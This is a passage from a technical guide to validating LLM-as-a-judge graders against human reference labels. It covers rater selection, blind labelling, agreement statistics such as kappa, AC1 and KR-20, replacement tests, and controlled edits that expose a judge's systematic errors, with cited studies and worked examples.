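The AIME precision is based on only 19 certified answers. On GPQA, checking cuts the wrong answers that reach users from about 44 to 4 per 100 questions, but leaves 65 unanswered. Ignoring computing costs, checking is worthwhile there if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as no answer. On MATH-500, checking prevents only two wrong answers per 100 questions and leaves 13 unanswered, so a wrong answer would have to be nearly seven times as harmful as no answer for checking to be worthwhile.

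Voting may achieve the same result more simply. Gupta and colleagues ran the solver eight times on each GPQA question, which used about as much output text as Theoria, and kept the answers on which enough runs agreed. At Theoria's coverage of 35%, 82.9% of the kept answers were correct. Theoria's lead of 4.8 points could easily be due to chance (95% interval −8.2 to 18.5), so the study gives no clear reason to prefer Theoria for selecting answers.

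Theoria also produces written reasoning, which voting doesn't, but that reasoning is less reliable than the answers. Outside LLM auditors accepted only 61.0% to 67.6% of the certified arguments on GPQA. The one auditor that reviewed all 105 arguments rejected 25 whose answers matched the key. Some of these rejections may be wrong, since no person checked them.

A decline is also weak evidence that an answer is wrong. In a diagnostic run, 88 of 100 questions finished without a technical error. Of those, 52 ended in a decline before any judge saw the argument, because the model had failed to write the steps in a valid form.

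If such a grader certified 350 of the company's 1,000 answers, the company couldn't report their precision as the assistant's success rate, because the grader may have certified mostly answers to easy questions. The company would need another way to grade the other 650. Alternatively, it could let the assistant send only certified replies and pass the remaining questions to staff. The 90% standard would then apply to the replies the assistant sends, but people would still need to label a sample of them to find out how many are acceptable.

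## Building the human reference labels

The company estimated its judge's error rates from 240 answers labelled by staff, who also make mistakes. The judge passed 18 of the 90 answers that staff marked unacceptable, which gives a specificity of 80%. If staff misread the policy on six of those 18 and the answers were acceptable, the judge was right to pass them, and its specificity is 72 out of 84, or 86%. The company would see the same counts in either case, so it needs separate evidence that the labels are right.

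### From choosing raters to locking the test portion

Raters need the same expertise as the people whose judgment their labels represent. The company's claim is about what trained staff would accept, so trained staff should label the answers, preferably people who didn't build the assistant. At least two should label each answer, because with only one label the company can't tell how much the result depends on who did the labelling.

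The rubric should settle foreseeable disputes in advance. For their web tasks, Rosset and colleagues decided that a user who asked for a table through one booking site would usually accept another. They also decided that users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying a warranty they hadn't asked for. They describe recurring faults in rubrics written by language models, which people could easily repeat. Some criteria covered things nobody had requested. Others penalised the same mistake twice, for example by deducting points for picking the wrong neighbourhood and again for searching for hotels there.

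A pilot shows whether raters read the rubric the same way. They label a few dozen answers, compare their labels, and rewrite any criterion they interpreted differently. The company should leave these answers out of the final figures, because the raters have already discussed them.

The raters then label the real sample independently, without seeing the judge's grades or knowing which system wrote the answer. Rosset and colleagues measured how much seeing a judge's verdict changes people's labels. Outside raters first practised on 10 agent attempts with known labels, then labelled 106 attempts blind, and finally saw the judge's verdict and reasoning. They changed about 17% of their labels on whether the agent had succeeded. Of these 34 changes, 33 moved toward the judge's verdict, and 31 turned a success into a failure.

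An adjudicator, usually someone more senior, resolves the disagreements and records the reasons. She should also check some labels the raters agreed on, because two people can overlook the same thing. The company should keep the original labels, since the adjudicated ones don't show how often the raters disagreed.

Before anyone adjusts the judge, the company should set aside part of the labelled set and use it only for the final error rates. Otherwise, it may keep rewording the judge's instructions until they fit these particular answers. Rosset and colleagues developed their grader through 32 experiments on the same 140 labelled attempts. Its agreement with the labels reached a kappa of 0.64 on those attempts, but was 0.58 on the 106 new ones (kappa corrects for chance agreement and is explained in the next section). The second figure is safer to rely on, although the new attempts may simply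 have been harder to grade, since two older graders fell further between the two sets.

### Two bankers and 2,464 criteria

Dücker and colleagues followed several of these steps to build BankerVerifierBench, a set of labels for testing graders of investment-banking work. They drew 24 tasks at random from a benchmark of 100, the most their budget allowed. A typical task, such as modelling a leveraged buyout in a spreadsheet, takes a banker about five hours. Its rubric has 67 to 128 criteria, each of which the work either meets or doesn't. One AI model attempted 12 of the tasks and another attempted the rest, so that the labels wouldn't reflect only one model's weaknesses.

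Two practising investment bankers opened the files and independently labelled all 2,464 criteria, agreeing on 92.1% (kappa = 0.82). A senior reviewer resolved the roughly 195 disagreements and corrected other labels where necessary.

Dücker and colleagues used the labels to test their own grader, Gandalf, an agent that opens the files and decides for itself what to check. They compared it with other graders, including Archipelago, which converts the files to text first, and Agent-as-a-Judge, which follows a more fixed sequence of steps. These are their average results, with some counts worked out from the differences they report:

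| Grader and model | Unmet criteria wrongly passed (of 831) | Met criteria wrongly failed (of 1,633) | Share of criteria passed (final labels: 66.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, Gemini 3 Flash | 115 | 111 | 66.4% |
| Gandalf, GPT-5.4 | 37 | 156 | 61% |
| Gandalf, GPT-6.1-Sol | 22 | 266 | 56% |
| Archipelago, Gemini 3 Flash | about 98 | 156 | 64% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 296 | 159 | 72% |

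With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf's two kinds of error almost cancel out, so the pass rate it reports is nearly exact. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it rejects far more good work and underestimates the pass rate by about 10 points. The study's main measure, F1, which balances catching unmet criteria against false alarms, doesn't show this difference on its own because the two scores are similar (0.864 and 0.849).

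The labels have some weaknesses. Dücker and colleagues don't describe a pilot of the rubrics or a locked test portion, and they don't say whether the senior reviewer knew the graders' verdicts. The 2,464 labels also come from only 24 pieces of work, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of labels from separate pieces would.

Gandalf also had the highest F1 on a second, unpublished dataset of 396 labelled criteria on personal-assistant tasks, which gives some reassurance. But Archipelago wrongly failed half of the criteria that the work met there, compared with about 10% in banking. Error rates measured on one kind of work may therefore be badly wrong for another, so the company needs labels on its own customers' questions.

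### Successes that another expert disputed

Expert labels can be doubtful even when the experts usually agree. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 attempts by web agents, labeled by experts who agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 randomly chosen attempts that were labeled successful and had finished within their step limit. The expert disputed 8 of the labels. In one of these cases, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

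Eight out of 30 is 27%, but with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be from about 14% to 44%. The expert also applied Rosset and colleagues' own definition of success, so some of the eight may reflect a different standard rather than a mistake. And because the expert looked only at successes, they couldn't find good attempts that the original raters had marked as failures.

If the disputed labels are wrong, they favour lenient graders, because correctly rejecting one of these attempts counts as a false reject and wrongly accepting it counts as correct.

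### When the choice of rater changes the result

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how much can depend on who does the labelling. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 health conversations, and four AI models answered the shortened versions. An appropriate response had to acknowledge the missing information, express uncertainty or ask a question. LLM judges from four companies graded all 200 responses. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labelled 50 of them without knowing which model had written each response or how the judges had graded it.

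Two independent clinicians rated the 50 responses. One found 52% appropriate and the other 70%, and they agreed on only 37 responses (kappa 0.47). Afrasyab agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 (kappa 0.88), so reporting only that comparison would have made the labels seem excellent.

A majority vote of the three raters doesn't solve this problem. Judging by the counts, Afrasyab, the third rater, cast the deciding vote on all 13 responses that divided the clinicians and sided with the stricter one on 10 of them. Afrasyab sensibly uses the two clinicians' ratings as the main reference and the majority vote as a secondary one.

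The four LLM judges accepted between 66% and 84% of the same responses. All were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The choice of judge also changed how safe the models appeared. GPT-5.5 seemed overconfident in 14% of cases (the second-best result) when it graded its own answers, but in 30% (close to the worst) when the other three companies' models graded them. A later section covers judges that favour their own provider's models.

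The study is small, and its only author owns the company that funded it. A pilot might also have exposed problems with the prompts. When Afrasyab audited the 33 shortened prompts behind the 50 responses, 14 were still answerable, and 7 were rewriting or administrative tasks where expressing uncertainty was the wrong test. But bad prompts don't explain the whole disagreement. Of the 28 responses to clinical questions that did lack necessary information, the clinicians still accepted 46% and 68%.

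### Mistakes and defensible disagreements

Afrasyab suggests that both clinicians may have been right by their own standards. One may think a doctor should ask questions before giving any advice, while the other accepts conditional safety advice that admits uncertainty. More careful labelling wouldn't resolve this disagreement, whereas a rater who had made a mistake would correct it if she checked the evidence again.

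*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons a question may have no single correct answer. An instruction is ambiguous if it leaves out necessary context, as when a customer asks about a return without giving the purchase date. It is vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as a "polite" reply. The company can resolve some ambiguous cases by giving raters the customer's order history, and some vague ones by defining the term more precisely. In the remaining cases, it should record that either label is defensible.

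Forcing raters to choose one label can distort the comparison with a judge. Suppose 100 members of staff read a reply that offers store credit instead of a refund. Of these, 40 find it clearly acceptable, 20 find it clearly unacceptable, and 40 could defend either label. If everyone in the last group chooses "unacceptable" to be safe, that label gets 60 votes and becomes the reference. A judge that assesses the reply just as staff do, but passes it when both labels are defensible, would then be marked wrong most of the time.

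Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe this process with an equation:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters who, after careful thought, would consider each set of options reasonable (in this example, 40% only "acceptable", 20% only "unacceptable" and 40% both). E describes how lapses of attention change those sets, F describes how raters choose when they have to pick one option, and O is the resulting distribution of labels. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters' attention never lapses, O isn't enough to recover θ unless the options let raters express every possible view. For example, the same 40–60 split would result if 60 people found the reply clearly unacceptable.

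The simplest remedy is to add an option for "either label is defensible". In simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, a later version of the paper, tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. Judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with labels that allowed several reasonable options, though the usual loss is presumably smaller.

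In the simulations, raters' slips had less effect than forced choices on which judge ranked best. But slips did distort estimates of how common a property was, and the company's 90% standard applies to that kind of estimate.

The company still has to decide how to count answers that a grader could reasonably accept or reject. If 88% of answers are clearly acceptable and another 5% could be graded either way, the assistant scores 88% or 93%, depending on the rule. The company should choose the rule before it sees the results, and report both figures.

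### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Evaluators often treat agreement between human raters as the best result an automated grader could achieve. Rosset and colleagues report a kappa of 0.58 between their grader and the human labels, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between the raters. They conclude that the grader agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

The rate at which human raters agree with each other is a useful comparison, but a judge can agree with them more often than that. Suppose two raters are each right 95% of the time and make mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of answers (0.95² + 0.05²), but a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 95%. A judge that only matches the raters' agreement with each other is about as accurate as one rater.

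Adjudicated labels allow a stricter test. The two bankers disagreed on 7.9% of the criteria, and each time one of them matched the final label, so these disagreements account for an average error rate of about 4% per banker. Gandalf with GPT-5.4 differed from the final labels on 7.8% of the criteria. That is close to the bankers' disagreement rate but about twice their average error rate, unless the senior reviewer also overturned many labels on which both bankers had agreed.

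A judge can also catch errors that raters miss. One of Rosset and colleagues' tasks was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. A rater initially approved the agent's choice because it had applied the right filters, but the judge flagged a cheaper car still visible in the results. Anyone could confirm this correction by checking the listing. However, a persuasive but mistaken explanation might also change a rater's mind, so labels that raters revise after reading the judge's explanation are no longer independent of the judge.

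If the company suspects that its judge grades more accurately than its staff, it should collect blind labels first and keep them. For each disagreement, the adjudicator should see the case for passing and the case for failing, without knowing which came from the judge, and base her decision on evidence such as a line in the policy. She should also review a random sample of the answers on which staff and judge agreed, because if she reviews only disagreements, every change she makes will bring the labels closer to the judge's. The company can then report the judge's error rates against both the blind and the revised labels.

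When even the best available raters can't tell whether an answer is right, the company can test the judge on answers with planted errors, or use records that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as payment records for refunds.

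## Measuring agreement with human raters

Once the company has labels it trusts, it can measure how closely the judge's grades match them. Suppose the company draws 200 of the assistant's answers at random, and staff label them without seeing the judge's grades. The counts in this example are invented, as were those for the earlier sample of 240, which contained far more unacceptable answers.

| | Staff: acceptable | Staff: unacceptable | Total |
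|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 176 | 10 | 186 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The judge agrees with staff on 176 passes and 10 fails, or 93% of the answers. But a judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with staff on 180, or 90%. Statisticians have proposed several alternatives to raw agreement, and the same four counts make the judge look excellent or mediocre depending on which one is used.

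### What each measure hides

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (176 + 10) / 200 | 93% | Passing everything would already give 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.930 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844) | 0.55 | Whether the errors are false accepts or false rejects |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − 0.070 / 0.156 | 0.55 | The same |
| Gwet's AC1 | (0.930 − 0.156) / (1 − 0.156) | 0.92 | Passing everything would already give 0.89 |
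| Sensitivity | 176 / 180 | 0.978 | How the judge treats unacceptable answers |
| Specificity | 10 / 20 | 0.50 | How the judge treats acceptable answers |
| Youden's J | 0.978 + 0.50 − 1 | 0.478 | Which of the two error rates is higher |

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. The judge passes 93% of the answers and staff accept 90%. If they graded independently, they would both pass 83.7% of the answers (0.93 × 0.90) and both fail 0.7% (0.07 × 0.10), so they would agree on 84.4% by luck. Kappa divides the agreement beyond that level by the most that was possible:

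κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is symmetric between the judge and the staff, so it doesn't show which of them was wrong. If their ratings were swapped, the judge would fail 10 of 186 acceptable answers and pass 4 of 14 unacceptable ones, and kappa would still be 0.55. But the judge's specificity would be 71%, and it would understate the assistant's success rate instead of overstating it.

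Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement (7%) to the disagreement that would result from shuffling all 400 labels (15.6%). It works with any number of raters, missing labels and graded scores. For two raters who both label every item, alpha nearly equals kappa.

Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for samples in which nearly all labels are alike. He assumes that raters guess only on hard items, and he treats a lopsided split of labels as a sign that few items were hard. His formula for chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of passes. Here π is 0.915, so chance agreement is 15.6%. Alpha uses almost the same number as its expected disagreement, which puts its chance agreement at about 84%. The two measures therefore make nearly opposite assumptions about chance agreement, and the four counts aren't enough to determine which is right.

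Sensitivity and specificity are the most informative about the judge because they measure the two kinds of error separately, taking the staff's labels as correct. The judge passes nearly every acceptable answer, but also half of the unacceptable ones. With only 20 unacceptable answers in the sample, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. One answer in ten is unacceptable, so the company would have to label about 1,000 answers to find 100 unacceptable ones. J is uncertain for the same reason. It would also be 0.478 for a judge with sensitivity and specificity swapped, which would fail half of the acceptable answers.

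The company should publish the four counts, because readers can calculate all of these measures from them. It will also need the two error rates later to correct the score.

### Why kappa can be low when nearly everyone agrees

Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the judge. If the judge keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, its results change with the share of acceptable answers as follows:

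| Acceptable answers | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.9% | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 93.0% | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 99% | 97.3% | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.48 |

In the last row, chance alone would produce 96.4% agreement. The judge could beat that by at most 3.6 points and beats it by 0.9, so kappa is low. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because more than four in five of the judge's fails would be mistakes. But it doesn't mean the judge has become worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

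Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* They asked GPT-5.4 to assess whether states had violated the right to free expression in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students then checked whether each response contained the four steps of the Court's test. The students disagreed on 11 of 240 steps, and pairs of students agreed 97% of the time on average. Yet Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.14.

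Raina and colleagues call the low value an artefact because nearly every step was present, which made chance agreement very high. That is largely right, but their published averages imply that only 13 of the students' 720 labels marked a step as missing. Those 13 labels were spread over the 11 disputed steps, so there was no step that all three students considered missing. The students agreed when a step was present, but there is almost no evidence that they can agree when one is missing. AC1 would be about 0.97 for the same labels, which would hide this lack of evidence.

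Testing whether raters or judges recognise failures therefore requires a sample with plenty of failures. The company could add failures from older versions of the assistant, as long as it reports the mix and doesn't treat the enriched sample as typical.

### Graded scores

On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa penalises disagreements by their size:

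κw = 1 − Σ wij Oij / Σ wij Eij

Here Oij is the share of items that one rater grades i and the other grades j, and Eij is the share expected by chance. The usual weight is (i − j)², so a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. With only two grades, quadratic weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) used weighted kappa to check an LLM judge that grades, on five levels, how much of a hidden scientific law a model has recovered. Five experts labelled 135 of the judge's cases. The judge matched their combined label exactly on only 66.7% of these cases but missed by more than one level on just two, and its weighted kappa was 0.84. Weighted kappa is a fair summary if the scores will be averaged. If a pass mark lay between two levels, however, a one-level miss could reverse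 a verdict, and the evaluator would need to measure agreement on pass and fail at that mark.

Huang and colleagues consider the judge reliable because its agreement with the combined label of five experts, 0.84, lies within the range for pairs of experts, 0.74 to 0.90. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because a combined label is less noisy than one expert's label. They also compared the judge with each expert separately, which is fairer, and found kappas of 0.66 to 0.88 across this and two other grading tasks. They sampled similar numbers of cases from each level of the judge's scores. This prevented one common label from dominating kappa, but the results therefore describe the sample and not the benchmark's usual output.

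### What a cut-off can justify

None of these measures comes with a natural pass mark. One influential set of cut-offs comes from automated essay scoring. In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out guidelines for the Educational Testing Service, with three thresholds for agreement:

| Measure | Threshold | The company's judge |
|---|---|---|
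| Quadratic weighted kappa between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 | 0.55, so it fails |
| Loss of agreement compared with two human raters | At most 0.10 | Passes only if two members of staff agree at 0.65 or less |
| Difference between the mean scores, in standard deviations | At most 0.15 | 0.11, so it passes |

The 0.70 threshold is a convention. A correlation of 0.70 means that one set of scores accounts for about half of the variance in the other (0.7² = 0.49), which does not indicate how many false accepts a particular use can tolerate. Kappa also changes with the mix of answers, so the same judge could pass this threshold on one sample and fail it on another.

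The limit on mean scores is too loose for the company. Its judge passes 93% of answers when staff accept 90%, and this three-point error is larger than the two points by which the company's score of 92% exceeds the standard. A difference that is small relative to the spread of essay scores can still change whether a system meets a fixed pass mark.

Williamson and colleagues list agreement as only one of five kinds of evidence. The others are whether the program suits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether the results hold across tasks and test forms, and how the scoring affects groups of test takers. Their guidelines cover programs that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. Meeting the thresholds can therefore justify using a program alongside people on a particular test, if the other evidence is also good. Testing programmes still use agreement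 measures. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, for example, includes exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa among its metrics for the state's scoring engine.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Instead of choosing a cut-off for kappa, an evaluator can ask whether the judge does as well as another human rater would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this question into a statistical test:

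1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels it too.
2. The evaluator leaves out one person. For each item, she counts how many of the remaining people agree with the judge, and how many agree with the person she left out. (For numerical scores, she compares distances instead.)
3. She calculates the share of items on which the judge matched the others at least as well as that person did, and the share on which the person matched them at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both shares.
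4. She tests whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
5. She repeats this for every person and corrects the results for having run several tests.
6. The winning rate is the share of people the judge beats. If it is at least 0.5, the judge passes.

Suppose three members of staff label 100 answers, and the company compares the judge with one of them, Ana, on how well each matches the other two. The judge does at least as well as Ana on 92 answers, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 95. With ε at 0.2, the company subtracts 0.2 from Ana's 0.95 and compares the judge's 0.92 with the resulting 0.75, so the judge clearly wins. With ε at 0, the judge couldn't win, because Ana's score is slightly higher.

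Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, ranging from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. With plain prompts, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets. Adding four worked examples to the prompt led to passes on a ninth. No model passed on MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbots' answers, although this is the task closest to ordinary LLM judging. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Results also varied between criteria within a dataset, so an evaluator should test each criterion separately. On the lesion images, every model tested passed on colour features, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

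The allowance, ε, has a large effect on the result. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and that every model failed on all but one dataset when it was below 0.05. They recommend 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd-workers, partly because experts cost more to hire. That makes sense for a researcher who has to label thousands of texts on a small budget, but less sense for a release decision, because money saved on labelling doesn't help a customer who gets a wrong answer. The company should set ε before it sees the results, according to how many extra errors it can tolerate.

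This test can also mislead when most answers get the same label. Suppose the three members of staff agree on every answer, accepting 90 and rejecting 10. A judge that passes everything ties with each of them on 90 answers and loses on 10. Its share is 0.90, which is significantly higher than 1.00 − 0.20, so it beats all three people and passes the test with a J of 0. Calderon and colleagues point out this flaw, using the example of summaries that nearly always received the top score for consistency. They correct for it by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. The 10 rejected answers then count as much as the 90 accepted ones, so the judge's share drops to 0.5 and it fails.

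A judge can also pass the test because the human raters are poor, so Calderon and colleagues ask evaluators to report how well the raters agree with one another. They also prove that, for pass-or-fail labels, the test's ideal judge always returns the raters' majority vote, so a judge loses credit when it is right and most raters are wrong. Passing the test is a good reason to let the judge replace one rater, but the company still needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity to interpret its 92%.

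### Statistics that need no labels

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators have begun to use reliability statistics from educational testing that can be calculated from the judge's grades alone. Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that these statistics reflect the graded answers as much as the judge.

One of them is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which applies when a grader marks each answer on K criteria:

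KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pj(1 − pj) / s²)

Here pj is the share of answers that pass criterion j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that pass one criterion tend to pass the others, whether or not those grades are correct.

Zhu assembled 210 short answers to science questions from prepared sentences, so the correct grade on each of ten criteria was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them and returned usable grades for 180. It was wrong on 4.72% of its decisions, and nearly all of these errors were false accepts. KR-20 was 0.522 on the model's grades and 0.523 on the correct ones. Since a perfect grader would have had nearly the same KR-20, the 0.52 does not measure the model's reliability as a grader.

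KR-20 depends mainly on how much the answers differ in quality. It rises when some answers are excellent and pass most criteria while others are dreadful, and it falls toward zero when all are about equally good, however well the judge grades them. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% produced values from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on the answers. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% got almost the same coefficient (0.451 and 0.457) when the less accurate judge graded a more varied set.

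The near-perfect match between 0.522 and 0.523 is partly luck. Errors scattered at random would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within certain answers and questions, which pushed it back up. Zhu also tested two statistics that evaluators could mistake for the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision. With a pass mark of five criteria out of ten, the results were:

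| | Judge's grades | Correct grades |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy of the pass or fail | 0.928 | 1 |
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index, Φ(λ) | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

The judge scores higher than a grader that never errs on the last two statistics. These statistics don't measure agreement with human raters. Φ(λ) compares how far the answers' underlying scores lie from the pass mark with how far their observed scores do. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether a pass or fail would stay the same with a different selection of criteria, which is useful when designing a rubric.

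The experiment is small, with one judge and, after exclusions, 13 questions, and its answers are artificial. But the argument doesn't depend on those details. When one judge grades everything with one prompt, its errors are mixed with differences among the answers and criteria, and no calculation on the grades alone can separate them. Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on the correct grades too and reporting both, along with error rates for each criterion. Error rates are also more useful for deciding what to fix. In the experiment, 5 of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

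### Consistency and correctness

Evaluators can also repeat the grading to measure a judge's consistency, but a consistent judge can make the same mistake every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, grade 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people graded the same responses.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
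|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. The human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967, unusually high for ratings of quality, so disagreement among the raters can't explain the gap. The overall correlations also hide large differences between subjects. LLaMA-3-8B's correlation was 0.592 on factual questions but only 0.026 on mathematics. Both judges are old and small, and the responses came from GPT-2, which is weaker still, so we can infer little about current judges from the size of the gap.

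If a judge both passes and fails the same answer, however, one of the grades must be wrong. The MCP-Atlas judge that changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks therefore got at least 72 of its 1,000 grades wrong.

Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 score how thoroughly each legal response covered the four steps. The judges agreed with each other more than the law students did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average score (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges follow a pattern of their own instead of human judgment.

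The students' scores are too noisy to support such a firm conclusion. If we take the alpha of 0.09 as the reliability of one student, the average of three has a reliability of about 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. Even a judge that perfectly tracked whatever the students had in common would then correlate with their average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks reasonably good given that limit. The judges may be better than they appear, but we can't establish that from their agreement with one another.

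### Single answers and rankings

A judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank systems correctly, because random errors tend to cancel out when scores are averaged. Raina and colleagues compared three prompts: a bare request, a request with the Court's official guide, and a request with an expert's step-by-step instructions. All three students and all three judges ranked the expert's instructions first, the guide second and the bare request third.

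The judges scored lower than the students, however. The students' average scores for thoroughness were 4.45, 4.22 and 3.95, and the judges' were 4.13, 4.00 and 3.61. With a pass mark of 4.2, the students would have passed two of the prompts and the judges none. The matching order is also only modest evidence of agreement, because two random rankings of three prompts would match one time in six.

High agreement on individual answers doesn't guarantee that a judge will rank assistants correctly. Suppose a judge agrees with staff on 93% of the answers from each of two assistants. Staff accept 88% of the first assistant's answers and 92% of the second's. If all the judge's errors on the first are false accepts and all its errors on the second are false rejects, the judge will accept 95% of the first assistant's answers and 85% of the second's, and so rank the first assistant higher when staff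 rank it lower.

To validate a ranking, an evaluator has to label answers from several systems and compare the judge's order with the human one. Kendall's tau measures this agreement as the number of pairs of systems in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The number of systems limits the evidence, since five systems give only ten pairs however many answers people label. The systems should also be close in quality, because almost any judge can tell a very good system from a very bad one.

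The company has one assistant and a fixed standard, so a correct ranking wouldn't help it. It needs to know how many of its 920 passes are false accepts, and whether certain kinds of answer account for most of them.

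## Finding an LLM judge's systematic errors

The judge that agreed with staff on 93% of answers also passed half of the answers that staff rejected. To fix this, the company needs to know what the wrongly passed answers have in common. They may be unusually polite or long, or contain a kind of mistake that the judge rarely detects. Such errors don't average out when more answers are graded, and they can favour one system over another.

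### Changing one thing at a time

Controlled edits can expose an LLM judge's systematic errors. The tester first changes one feature of an answer without affecting its correctness, and the grade should stay the same. She then changes the answer's correctness without affecting its style, and the grade should change.

Suppose the company takes 100 answers that staff accepted and makes two copies of each. It adds a courteous paragraph with no new information to one copy. In the other, it keeps the length and tone but makes one fact wrong, for example by turning a 30-day return period into 60 days. Staff who don't know how the company edited each copy confirm that the first kind is still acceptable and the second isn't. The judge then grades every text separately (the counts are invented):

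| Edit | Passes both versions | Passes original, fails copy | Fails original, passes copy | Fails both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous paragraph added | 92 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| One fact made wrong | 60 | 33 | 1 | 6 |

The judge passes 93 of the 100 originals and gives 94 of the padded copies the same grade as the originals, but it also passes 61 of the 100 wrong copies. The company needs both tests because a judge that passed everything would score perfectly on the padded copies without catching any of the wrong ones.

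Five of the six grades that changed after the company added the paragraph went from fail to pass, which suggests that courtesy raises the judge's grades. However, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time, so the company should edit more answers before drawing a conclusion. It also can't treat 61% as the judge's false-accept rate on real work, because the company chose the mistakes itself.

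### Seven judges and 342 edits

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on seven LLM judges. The judges assessed whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Scope edits made the claim broader, and strength edits made it more certain. For example, if the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve performance in one basin, a scope edit could change "one basin" to "all basins", and a strength edit could delete "may". The harmless edits changed only formatting, clause order or formality.

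One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and the judges came from other families. Three people who didn't know which version was the original then decided whether each edit had changed how much the sentence claimed. In an earlier version of the study, a model made this decision and rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed the other checks. It noted each change but treated it as unimportant. Keeping this filter would have removed the edits that judges were most likely to miss.

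People also found that some edits meant to leave the verdict unchanged could change it. The model had padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim the evidence doesn't support. Banning a list of such phrases mostly fixed this, but the annotators still disagreed about whether added detail changes a claim. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped both types of edit that changed length, leaving 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that shouldn't.

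The unit of analysis is the original sentence. A sentence with several hedges allows several edits, and these aren't independent tests. The study's formula for sensitivity to real changes first averages over the edits to each sentence and then over sentences:

R = (1/n) Σi (1/mi) Σj cij

Here n is the number of original sentences, mi is the number of edits to sentence i, and cij is 1 if edit j changed the verdict and 0 if it didn't. To calculate margins of error, the researchers resampled whole sentences with all their edits. A plain average over edits gives the same published figures, so the choice of average seems to matter little here, but it would matter if the company made ten copies of one answer and only one of another.

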